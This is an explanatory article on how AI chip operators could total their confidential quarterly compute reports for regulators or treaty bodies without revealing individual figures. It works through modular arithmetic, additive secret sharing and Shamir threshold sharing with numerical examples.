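# Adding up AI operators' confidential compute reports with secret shares and pairwise masks

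## Why add up compute reports without seeing them

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties add up their private numbers without revealing them to anyone, including whoever receives the sum. In AI policy, it might be used to total the computation done by AI chips. Companies train and run large AI models in data centers with thousands of these chips, and governments treat the amount of computation, or "compute", as a rough guide to how capable and risky a model may be. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed.

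An operator is a company that runs AI chips. Its compute report is its own figure for how much computation those chips performed in one reporting period, such as a quarter. The aggregator, which might be a national regulator or a treaty body, wants the total across all operators. Operators treat their individual figures as trade secrets, and for some purposes the aggregator needs only the total.

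### What operators know, and why they keep it quiet

Operators meter their chips closely for their own reasons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies can observe. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Monitoring systems log power draw and the traffic between machines, and some companies also log how busy each chip is. By design, cloud companies cannot see the customer's code and data, but they don't need either to estimate a FLOP count. AI companies are probably no less careful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, expects them to track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure.

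Combined with the number of chips a company owns, a quarterly FLOP count shows how much of the time those chips sit idle, and so how business is going. A sudden rise may indicate a large training run months before the resulting model appears. Outsiders can already make less detailed estimates from a company's spending. The count often reveals a customer's confidential information too, because some leading AI developers have exclusive partnerships with one cloud company, and the operator's count is then close to the developer's own.

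The stakes are higher between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that any cheating has a state's resources behind it. On those assumptions, a rival can tell how far a national AI project has got from its FLOP count.

### What a total can settle

The least contentious use of compute totals is statistical. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. The companies would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers claim and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules. The totals would come from those records. Heim and colleagues argue that aggregated and anonymized usage data would let a government follow the demand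 for compute and respond to unequal access or a market that is becoming less competitive, without prying into individual companies. For those last two problems, the government would need separate totals for groups such as universities and start-ups, as well as a grand total. But whoever adds up the figures normally sees every one of them.

Totals would have a more demanding use under a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking such an agreement into two parts: showing that the declared uses of compute obey the rules, and showing that there are no undeclared uses. For known data centers, the second part is a matter of bookkeeping, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The data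 center then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Suppose inspectors have counted a country's chips and concluded that the chips can perform at most 100 units of computation in a quarter. The declared uses add up to 70. The country still has to explain the other 30 units as idle time, repairs or something else, but they are too few for a forbidden run that would take 40. Both papers discuss checks on individual data centers, whereas a national sum cannot show which site the missing 30 units belong to. But the sum is more useful against distributed training, which worries Scher and Thiergart. In distributed training, many modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, jointly carry out one large run. Each site's gap might look harmless even if the gaps together were enough for the run.

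A total doesn't show who ran a particular large training job, or whether there was one. A sector total of 10²⁷ FLOP could come from one run of that size or from a thousand runs of 10²⁴. This seriously limits its use, because most compute rules concern single models. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). (Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips for about three months.) *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. The four that name thresholds would ban training runs above some figure between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

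The one exception is a total below the threshold, which would rule out a forbidden run within the period because no job can be larger than the sum of all jobs. A run that straddles two periods could still go undetected. Heim and colleagues make the same point about a single customer, whose total use caps the size of any one workload. For a whole sector the exception hardly matters, because everyday use of finished models counts toward the same total and will push it far above any threshold.

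Some proposals need itemized figures rather than a sector total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that cloud companies report twice a year how many FLOP each customer used, either to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, or to accredited auditors. They say the companies would probably also have to share information with one another, since a customer could evade a limit by splitting its work among several of them. Operators might be able to detect this splitting by adding up their confidential figures for one named customer at a time, which would still conceal how much each operator sold. They would first have to agree on who the customers are, and a customer could prevent that by using shell companies.

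### Reporting duties in late 2026

None of the main reporting duties in force in early December 2026 requires operators to report how many FLOP their chips performed in a given period. The United States came closest with Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of very large clusters to report the existence and location of those clusters. A draft rule under the order would also have required cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers, along with names, addresses and means of payment (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*).

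The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures the chips' capacity rather than their actual use. The rule also has a reporting condition for shipments to American-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever exports or transfers the chips must do this reporting. Avellar and Grunewald mention an older arrangement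 closer to a compute report, under which data centers with "validated end user" status must keep chip inventories and report to the bureau every six months.

Chinese operators also report their capacity, and do so every quarter. Officials convert every chip, whether running, under construction or planned, to a single scale of theoretical peak speed, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Inspectors visit a random selection of at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check the electricity and traffic meters.

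The remaining disclosure rules and proposals mostly cover electricity and water. The EU already collects energy data from data centers of 500 kilowatts or more. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more on November 27, with comments open until January 26, 2027 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). Two bills would go further. One would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The other covers ownership, energy and water, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). Energy figures are at best a rough guide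 to computation, because a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to the work it does.

There is no public record of a regulator, treaty body or pilot project adding up compute reports cryptographically. Existing practical experience comes from other fields, including banking.

The simple alternative is a trusted body that collects every figure and publishes only the sum. China's capacity statistics already rely on central collection. Officials can query an odd figure, correct a mistake, wait for a late report and work out unplanned breakdowns. The US government could probably require such reporting too, since Lu concludes that the constitution likely permits a duty to report objective metrics such as processing power used, as distinct from customers' data. But one office then holds every operator's secret, and a single break-in or vindictive official can expose them all. Baker and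 colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint could centralize information and power. For a domestic regulator with a good record of keeping secrets, the trusted body is probably the better choice. Rival states may have no body they all trust, and cryptography is more useful in that case.

### Arithmetic on a clock

The cryptographic methods hide a number by adding a random one to it, but with ordinary addition the result can reveal the original number. Suppose an operator's figure is a whole number from 0 to 11, and the operator adds a random number from the same range. A result of 22 can only come from 11 plus 11, and a result of 0 can only come from 0 plus 0, so either result reveals the figure.

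Addition modulo R cures this. The modulus R is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around to zero, as on a clock face where 12 counts as 0. Nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock:

5 + 9 = 14, and 14 − 12 = 2, so 5 + 9 ≡ 2 (mod 12).

Somebody who sees only the 2 learns nothing about the 5. The figure could be 0 with a random number of 2, 1 with a random number of 1, or 3 with a random number of 11. Each of the twelve possible figures goes with exactly one random number, and all twelve random numbers were equally likely, so more computing power does not help an eavesdropper. The operator must choose each random number with equal probability from the whole range and use it only once. If it adds the same 9 to a figure of 5 in one quarter and 8 in the next, it sends 2 and then 5, and anyone who sees both can tell that its figure rose by 3.

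Numbers that wrap around at R can still be added correctly. Suppose R is 12, as on a clock, and three operators have the figures 3, 4 and 2. They add the random numbers 7, 9 and 8, and send 10, 1 and 10. These add up to 21, which is 9 on the clock, the true total. The random numbers cancel because they add up to 24, which is 0 on the clock. R must be larger than any possible total, because with an R of 12 a total of 15 would come out as 3. Compute reports therefore need an enormous R.

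The hard part is producing random numbers that cancel like this when nobody, including the aggregator, may know all of them. In one family of methods, pairs of operators agree on masks, which one operator adds to its report and the other subtracts. In the other, each operator splits its report into random-looking shares that add up to the report modulo R and sends them to different parties.

### Snoops, cheats and dropouts

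How safe a method is depends on the kind of adversary it faces. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol, the agreed sequence of messages, but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. For example, a regulator might compute the total correctly and then comb through its logs. An active adversary may break the protocol. It might tell half of the operators that a company has dropped out and the other half that it has not, hoping to unmask the company's report by combining their different replies.

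Either kind of adversary may have help from colluding operators, who pool what they know with the aggregator to uncover another operator's figure. Cloud companies compete with one another and some share large customers, so they have both motive and opportunity to collude.

A dropout is an operator that starts a round and stops answering before it ends. The cause may be a crashed server, a legal department's concerns or a government's withdrawal from the treaty. In the clock example, suppose the second operator never sends its 1. The aggregator holds 10 and 10, which add up to 8 on the clock, while the two remaining operators' actual figures add up to 5. The total is useless because it lacks the second operator's random number, 9, which was supposed to cancel the other two. The operators whose reports enter a given total are its counted set.

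Cryptographers define the ideal result by imagining a trusted clerk who receives every operator's report in private, adds up the figures, and tells the aggregator only the total and the names of the operators counted. A method reaches this ideal if the aggregator, together with any operators colluding with it, learns nothing more than the clerk would have told them. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a design for markets in data, sets a similar goal and also requires that enough parties take part before the aggregate is released. This matters because if a total covers only two operators and one colludes with the aggregator, they can subtract that operator's figure to get the other's, even if a trusted clerk did the adding.

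The clerk also would not notice if an operator lied and reported half of its true figure, because the only effect would be a lower total. Open reporting has much the same weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. But an official who can read the individual reports may at least notice one that looks wrong.

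## Turning a compute report into a number that can be masked

Operators can only add up their figures in secret if they have already agreed on what to count. The usual starting point is a short formula. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies calculate each customer's use as

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.

An accelerator is an AI chip, and its peak speed is a theoretical maximum. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chip reached while running.

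Take five fictional operators, A to E, that report every quarter. Operator A has 1,325,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. They ran for all 90 days of the quarter, or 7,776,000 seconds, at an average utilization of 40%:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 1,325,000 ≈ 4.12 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In units of 10²⁵ FLOP, A reports 412, B 365, C 290, D 118 and E 75, for a total of 1,260. The aggregator should learn only the total.

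### From logs to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald's formula is part of a scheme they call compute provisioning audits. They designed it for a rule that does not exist yet, which would cap how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to non-American customers if they want American chips. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and billing records, along with any measurements of utilization or power draw. It applies the formula, adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the chip-hours it billed. Its twice-yearly reports include the supporting records. To turn these figures into a compute report, an operator would add its customers' totals to its own use, since many cloud companies also train and run their own models.

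Utilization is the hardest of the four factors to determine. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One of the two fallbacks Avellar and Grunewald offer for operators that cannot measure it is to multiply the billed chip-hours by a default utilization. If the agreed default were 50%, A would report 515 instead of 412. If every operator used the default, the total would in effect just count chip-hours, so the operators might as well add up chip-hours, which they already use for billing.

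The other fallback is to estimate compute from electricity use. In principle, an operator can multiply its chips' power draw by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But Baker and colleagues point out that this efficiency varies with the type of operation, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. They think a model of the relationship could be quite accurate for a known workload, but a cloud company often doesn't know the workload.

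Operators also have to keep amounts of compute separate from speeds. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an agreement can state its limit in FLOP, in FLOP/s or in other measures such as total processing performance. Figures in different measures cannot go into the same sum. If A entered its combined peak speed of about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by mistake, the figure would round to zero units of 10²⁵.

### One counting rule for everyone

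Even operators that measure carefully can get different answers for the same job, partly because of recomputation. Training a neural network alternates between a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

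*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) counts the backward pass as twice as much computation as the forward pass. A training step therefore takes as much computation as three forward passes, or four if the chips repeat the whole forward pass, which is a third more. The paper also describes a selective version that repeats only part of the forward pass. By its formulas, this adds about 1% for a model that processes 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time and has layers 12,288 numbers wide.

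Baker and colleagues call the count without repeats "model FLOP" and the count with repeats "hardware FLOP". "Utilization" in the formula can refer to either. If A's 40% left out repeats, and its chips spent the whole quarter on training with full recomputation, A would report 412 in model FLOP or about 550 in hardware FLOP. Hardware FLOP is the better choice for a total meant to show how much computation the chips did, and a cloud company usually can't tell which operations are repeats. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a cheat could exploit the gap between the two counts to do forbidden work, and a total of model FLOP would leave that work out.

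The peak speed in the formula also has to match the number format that the chips used. Chips can calculate with long numbers or with shorter, less precise ones, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that halving the length typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. If A's chips used 8-bit numbers all quarter but A looked up the peak for 16-bit numbers, A would report half the compute it should.

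In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same in *Measuring Training Compute*. This rule is easy to follow, but if the whole sector switches to lower-precision numbers, the total can double without any new chips.

An operator that reuses figures AI developers have prepared for the EU could misreport its compute, even though the Commission's guidelines contain the same formula as Avellar and Grunewald's scheme. Those figures cover only the compute that went into one model. Developers may leave out recomputation, safety tests and failed experiments, and they don't count the everyday use of the finished model. They may also calculate from the model's design instead of from the hardware. The Joint Research Centre found that the two approaches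 differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates. The Commission also accepts an error of 30%, which on A's report would be 124 units in either direction, more than D's entire report.

The same job can also be counted twice. Under the EU guidelines the model's developer counts it, whereas in Avellar and Grunewald's scheme the cloud company does. Suppose D used 60 units of computation on chips rented from A. A's 412 already includes those 60, so if D also adds them to its own 118, the total is 1,320 instead of 1,260.

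An aggregator that sees only the sum cannot tell whether two operators have reported the same chips, so the operators need to agree on who reports which data center before the first round. The natural rule is that the company that physically runs the chips reports them, because it has the meters. The operators would need to decide separately how to treat resellers and jointly owned data centers.

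### Units, range and modulus

The cryptographic methods work on whole numbers from 0 to R − 1, where R is the modulus, the value at which the arithmetic wraps around to zero. Each operator therefore divides its figure by an agreed unit and rounds the result to a whole number.

With a unit of 10²⁵ FLOP, rounding changes each report by at most half a unit. For five operators that is at most 2.5 units, or 0.2% of the total, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about utilization. But each operator should round only once, after adding up all its compute. If a cloud company has 1,000 customers that each used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its total is 400 units, but rounding each customer's figure first would make the report zero. An operator whose total is below half a unit would also report zero, so a sector with many small operators needs a smaller unit.

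The next choice is the largest report that an operator may submit. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, give the rule for their own method, which adds up data from mobile phones. Let n be the number of participants and R_U the number of values that each may choose from, so that reports run from 0 to R_U − 1. The largest possible total is n(R_U − 1). To keep it from wrapping around, R must be at least

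n(R_U − 1) + 1.

The five operators use R = 10,000, chosen to keep the sums readable. They can allow reports of up to 1,999, since 5 × 1,999 is 9,995, which is below R. Operator A's report could more than quadruple before it reached the limit.

Now suppose they had chosen R = 1,000 because no operator comes close to reporting 1,000 units. The true total of 1,260 would wrap around once, and the aggregator would get

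1,260 − 1,000 = 260.

The aggregator sees nothing wrong with 260. If it publishes that total, D and E will not notice the error, but A, B and C will, because each of them alone reported more than 260.

In practice, R can be much larger than the minimum needed. A count of 10²⁸ individual FLOP takes about 93 bits (binary digits), while ordinary processors work with 64 bits at a time. In units of 10²⁰ FLOP, the same amount is 100 million and takes only 27 bits. Five operators that may each report up to 10²⁸ FLOP need an R of at least 500,000,001, which takes 29 bits. They could set R to 2⁶⁴, because computers already wrap around at that point when they add 64-bit whole numbers. Each masked report would take eight bytes, and this R would leave room for far more operators and many years of growth.

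### Reports with several entries

A report can also be a list. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their method for lists with millions of entries, so a compute report with a few dozen would be no strain. Each entry gets its own random numbers, and the aggregator adds up each column separately. The five operators might divide their reports like this:

| Operator | Training | Inference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
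| A | 250 | 162 | 412 |
| B | 200 | 165 | 365 |
| C | 110 | 180 | 290 |
| D | 90 | 28 | 118 |
| E | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 660 | 600 | 1,260 |

Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions. The aggregator would see only the bottom row.

Adding columns to the report requires more rules about which compute belongs in each. When a developer uses one model to write training data for another, the chips are doing inference, but the European Commission generally counts that work toward the new model's training if the data isn't public. A cloud company would also have to ask its customers how they used the chips and trust their answers, because it can't see their code.

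Adding a column for each type of chip would help an aggregator that worries about particular hardware. But if C is the only operator with a certain chip, that column's total is C's own figure, and masking can't hide it. The operators should merge any such column with another before they start.

### Checks before masking

Suppose E's staff work in units of 10²⁴ FLOP by mistake and enter 750 instead of 75. The total rises from 1,260 to 1,935. An official with the individual reports would see that the smallest operator had overtaken the largest. The aggregator sees only a total that is about 50% too high. It may suspect a mistake if last quarter's total was near 1,260, but it can't tell who made it or whether the sector's compute use really rose.

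Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not check what participants enter, and they single out a doubled value as hard to detect. They suggest that participants could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a hidden number is within the permitted range without revealing it. They judged this too demanding for phones, although that would probably matter less to a few large companies that report four times a year. The proof would not have caught E's mistake, because 750 is well below the limit of 1,999. The same mistake by A would have produced 4,120, which is over the limit. Range checks are therefore much better at catching large operators' mistakes than small operators'.

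The most useful checks have to run on the operator's own computers, before it masks anything. If every operator uses the same software and enters its compute in plain FLOP, the software can convert the figure to the reporting unit. It can also flag a big jump from the previous quarter, much as a web form for a Boston wage survey warned employers about odd entries. A better test is to compare the figure with what the operator's chips could have done at full speed. If E's chips, like A's, ran at 40% utilization, their ceiling was about 188 units, and a report of 750 would mean they had run at 400% of it.

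These checks catch honest mistakes, but an operator that wants to lie can ignore the warnings. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the billing and utilization records go to the authorities along with the figures. Masking would be pointless if the aggregator received the same records. An accredited auditor could instead inspect them at the operator's offices and confirm the figure before the operator masks it, but then one more outsider would know the figure.

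## Additive secret sharing among the operators

Once every operator has a whole number to report, they can add the numbers up among themselves. Each operator splits its number into random pieces and distributes them so that no other operator holds enough pieces to work it out. To keep the tables small, this example uses only A, B and C, with R = 10,000 as before. They report 412, 365 and 290 units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the total should be 1,067.

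### Splitting, adding and releasing

A begins by drawing two random numbers from 0 to 9,999, one for each of the other operators. Suppose it draws 7,316 for B and 4,508 for C. It then works out a third number, for itself, that brings the sum to its own figure modulo R:

412 − 7,316 − 4,508 = −11,412 ≡ 8,588 (mod 10,000).

These three numbers are A's additive shares. A keeps 8,588 and sends one of the other two to B and the other to C. B and C split and share their own figures in the same way, so each operator holds three shares, one of its own and one from each of the others. Each operator adds its three shares modulo R and sends the subtotal to the aggregator.

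| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 8,588 | 7,316 | 4,508 | 412 |
| B's shares | 2,951 | 1,287 | 6,127 | 365 |
| C's shares | 9,043 | 3,862 | 7,385 | 290 |
| Subtotal | 582 | 2,465 | 8,020 | 1,067 |

The aggregator sees only the three subtotals. They add up to 11,067, which is 1,067 modulo 10,000. *Lecture 19*, from a Boston University course, explains that this works because the order of addition doesn't matter, so the nine shares have the same sum whether they are added by rows or by columns. The row sums are the secret figures, and the column sums look like random numbers.

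The operators have to send the shares over encrypted links. An eavesdropper who read all six shares sent and saw the subtotals could work out the share each operator kept. B's kept share is its subtotal minus the two shares it received, 2,465 − 7,316 − 3,862 ≡ 1,287, and adding the two shares B sent gives B's report, 365.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed essentially the same protocol for banks. Each bank sends a random number to every other bank, then publishes its own figure plus the numbers it received, minus the numbers it sent. The bank's figure minus the numbers it sent corresponds to the share that an operator keeps. They demonstrated the protocol on figures that were already public, the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010.

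### What colluding operators can learn

Abbe and colleagues prove that a single curious bank learns nothing beyond the total and its own figure if the banks do not collude. The protocol can also withstand collusion.

Suppose A and B pool everything they have to uncover C's figure. Before C releases its subtotal, they hold two of its three shares, 9,043 and 3,862. C drew both at random, without regard to its figure, so the two shares fit every possible figure equally well.

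C's subtotal then tells them nothing that the total would not. They know their own subtotals, so they could calculate C's from the total:

1,067 − 582 − 2,465 = −1,980 ≡ 8,020 (mod 10,000).

The same argument holds if any n − 1 operators collude against the last one. They learn only what follows from the total and their own figures, but that includes the last operator's figure, since 1,067 − 412 − 365 = 290. They could do the same subtraction if a trusted clerk had computed the total. Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, exclude this case from their analysis because there is no figure left to protect.

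The protocol hides individual reports when at least two operators stay out of the collusion. Suppose A works alone and wants to know how the remaining 655 units divide between B and C. B reported 365 and C reported 290, but A can't rule out 300 and 355. Those would be the reports if the share B kept were 1,222 instead of 1,287 and the share C sent to B were 3,927 instead of 3,862. B's subtotal would be the same, and so would every message A has seen. A similar adjustment works for any other division of the 655, so all of them are equally consistent with A's messages. With all five operators, if A, B and C colluded, they would learn that D and E together reported 193 units, but not that D reported 118 and E 75.

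### How many messages it takes

Each of the n operators sends one share to each of the n − 1 others and a subtotal to the aggregator. That makes n(n − 1) + n = n² messages, or 9 for three operators and 25 for five.

Additive sharing sends more numbers than necessary. *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation* (Sun, 2026) finds that the n parties must exchange at least n(n − 1)/(n − c) numbers for each number in the sum when one of them computes the total, up to c of them may collude and nobody drops out. For five operators and up to three colluders, the minimum is 10, while additive sharing would take 24 (20 shares and 4 subtotals).

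If c is 1, five messages are enough. The operator that wants the total sends a random number to a second operator, which adds its figure and passes the sum on. The others do the same around the ring until the sum returns to the first operator, which subtracts the random number and adds its own figure. But the two operators on either side of a third can work out its figure by subtracting the sum it received from the sum it passed on. Companies that send one another a few bytes every quarter have little reason to accept this risk to save 20 messages.

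Larger groups may care more. In Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues (2022), in *SwiftAgg*, 12 users form three groups of four and exchange shares only within their group. Each member of the first group passes its subtotal to a counterpart in the second, who adds its own and passes the sum to the third. That takes 36 shares, 8 handovers and 4 messages to the aggregator, compared with 144 messages if all 12 exchanged shares with one another. (*SwiftAgg* uses a more robust kind of share, which comes up below.)

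### One missing subtotal blocks the total

An operator that drops out before sending any shares does little harm. The others omit its row from the table and add up the rest.

Suppose B sends its shares but never sends its subtotal. The aggregator has 582 from A and 8,020 from C, which add up to 8,602. B's subtotal could be any number from 0 to 9,999, so the total could be too. A and C can't work out B's subtotal, because it includes the share that only B knows.

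With more operators, the others could restart without B, using fresh shares. This requires another round, which another dropout could also block. It can also expose B's report if B's old subtotal arrives late, because the aggregator can then compute the totals with and without B and subtract one from the other.

An operator that expects an embarrassing total can deliberately block it by withholding its subtotal. If the operators publish their subtotals one after another, the last operator can calculate the total before deciding whether to publish its own. It could also choose a false subtotal that produces any total it likes. Sending the subtotals privately to the aggregator removes this advantage, but any operator can still block the total.

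Cryptographers encountered this problem early in their work on electronic voting. In a 1986 scheme by Benaloh and Yung, several "tellers" counted the votes jointly, and no one could read an individual ballot unless all the tellers conspired. But if one teller failed, the election produced no result. Benaloh (1987), in *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms*, fixed this by using a scheme that needs only some of the shares to recover the result.

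### Shamir's polynomial

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to make such shares. His method, threshold sharing, splits a secret among n parties so that any t of them can rebuild it and any t − 1 learn nothing about it. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1.

To share a figure s, an operator draws random numbers a₁ to aₜ₋₁ and forms

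f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod R).

The first operator receives the polynomial's value f(1), the second receives f(2), and so on. Nobody receives f(0), which is the secret figure. Any t operators can use their points to find the polynomial and calculate f(0). Any t − 1 operators learn nothing about the figure from their points, because each candidate figure fits exactly one polynomial through those points, and all these polynomials are equally likely.

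R must now also be a prime larger than n. An R of 10,000 would leak information. With t = 2, for instance, the second operator receives s + 2a₁. Since 2a₁ stays even when it wraps around at 10,000, the share is odd exactly when the secret figure s is odd. A prime R removes such patterns and lets the operators divide, which they must do to rebuild the polynomial. The three operators can use 10,007, the next prime after 10,000. In practice, 2⁶¹ − 1 is a convenient choice because it is prime and fits in 64 bits.

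Operators can add shares of different figures because the shares are points on polynomials, and polynomials can be added. If A uses the line 412 + 5,230x and B uses 365 + 8,114x, the sum is another line, whose value at x = 0 is 412 + 365. Adding polynomials of degree t − 1 never raises the degree. Benaloh writes that "the sum of the shares of the secrets are shares of the sum". Operators can therefore run the same protocol as before, and any t subtotals are enough to find the total.

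### The three operators again, with t = 2

Operators A, B and C use the points x = 1, 2 and 3. Each draws one random slope: 5,230 for A, 8,114 for B and 3,377 for C. All sums are modulo 10,007.

| | Held by A (x = 1) | Held by B (x = 2) | Held by C (x = 3) | Secret (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 5,642 | 865 | 6,095 | 412 |
| B's shares | 8,479 | 6,586 | 4,693 | 365 |
| C's shares | 3,667 | 7,044 | 414 | 290 |
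| Subtotal | 7,781 | 4,488 | 1,195 | 1,067 |

Suppose B goes silent after handing out its shares, as it did before. The aggregator has 7,781 at x = 1 and 1,195 at x = 3. For any straight line F, F(0) = (3F(1) − F(3))/2, so

(3 × 7,781 − 1,195)/2 = 11,074 ≡ 1,067 (mod 10,007).

The total includes B's 365 units even though B dropped out, because A and C together hold enough shares of B's figure. Operators should know before they join that once they have handed out their shares, they can't withdraw their reports by dropping out.

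The subtotals still reveal nothing except the total. Benaloh proves this for any t − 1 conspirators, even if they see every subtotal. They can calculate t − 1 subtotals from their own shares, and the total gives them one more point on the polynomial, at x = 0. These t points determine all the other subtotals, so the conspirators learn nothing new from seeing them.

A spare subtotal can reveal a mistake. *Lecture 19* gives the example of a party that adds 10 to its subtotal. With additive shares, the total rises by 10 and nobody can tell. If C adds 10 here and all three operators answer, the subtotals of A and B give 1,067, but those of A and C give 1,062. The aggregator can tell that something is wrong, but not which operator caused it.

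An operator could also hand out shares that do not lie on one polynomial of degree t − 1 or less, so that the total depends on who answers. In Benaloh's test for this, the operator publishes encrypted shares of its real polynomial and of, say, 100 random polynomials. The others choose some of the 100 at random, and the operator must open them. It adds each of the rest to its real polynomial and opens only the sum, so the real figure stays hidden. Everything it opens must have degree t − 1 or less. If the real polynomial has a higher degree, then so does at least one of each random polynomial and its sum with the real one, and the operator would have to guess all 100 choices correctly to escape detection.

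### What threshold sharing costs

Any t operators can now rebuild every individual figure. A and C hold 8,479 and 4,693 from B, and can calculate

(3 × 8,479 − 4,693)/2 = 10,372 ≡ 365 (mod 10,007).

They do not need the aggregator's help or even the total, and B would not notice. They could also do it years later if they kept the shares, so operators should delete them after each round.

The threshold therefore has to satisfy two conditions. It must be larger than the number of colluding operators, c, and no larger than the number still answering after d dropouts:

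c < t ≤ n − d.

For five operators, the choices are:

| t | Colluding operators who cannot rebuild a figure | Missing subtotals that do not block the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Additive sharing offers the same protection as the bottom row (t = 5). If the aggregator publishes the total, there seems to be little reason to choose additive sharing over t = 4. Four colluding operators can subtract their own figures from the published total to find the fifth's, whatever t is, so lowering t from 5 to 4 gives up almost no privacy and allows one operator to go missing. If the total stays secret, t = 5 protects an operator against four rivals acting without the aggregator.

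Shamir suggests setting n = 2t − 1, which for five operators means t = 3. The operators can then recover the total even if two of them drop out, and two who collude can't recover the others' individual values. But if A, B and C colluded, they would learn D's 118 and E's 75 individually, whereas under additive sharing they would learn only the sum of 193. The choice between t = 3 and t = 4 depends on whether the operators worry more about collusion or about dropouts. For large companies with reliable computers and a legal duty to report, t = 4 is probably better.

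No value of t can protect five operators against both three colluders and two dropouts, and no other scheme can either, at least if the secrecy must hold against unlimited computing power. Zhao and Sun show that such secrecy is impossible unless more participants are sure to answer than may collude with the aggregator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, study groups without an aggregator, where every participant computes the total itself. They find that one more participant must answer, because whoever computes the total also knows its own secrets.

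Each share is also as long as the figure it protects, which hardly matters for a short compute report. For the much longer lists that phones send, Bonawitz and colleagues use Shamir's method to share short keys instead of the data. Operators could also give their shares to a few outside bodies instead of to one another, which changes who would have to collude to uncover a figure.

### Everyone must add the same reports

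Both kinds of sharing fail if the operators add up different sets of reports. Suppose B's share for A arrives but its share for C is lost. A's subtotal is still 7,781, but C can add only 6,095 + 414 = 6,509. The aggregator combines these two subtotals and gets 8,417, which is neither the total with B's report (1,067) nor the total without it (702).

The operators therefore have to settle the counted set after sending out their shares and before anyone releases a subtotal. Most simply, each operator tells the aggregator whose shares it has received. The aggregator then circulates a list of the operators whose shares reached everyone still taking part, and each operator adds up only the shares from that list. In *SwiftAgg*, users treat a silent member's shares as zero, which gives the same total if that member sent nothing to anyone.

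A cheating aggregator could circulate two different lists of operators to include. With five operators and t = 2, it could tell A and B to count everyone, and C and D to leave out E. Two subtotals are enough to recover each total, so it would learn both 1,260 and 1,185 and could subtract to get E's 75. Operators can prevent this by comparing lists before they answer. They should also refuse to release a second subtotal from the same shares.

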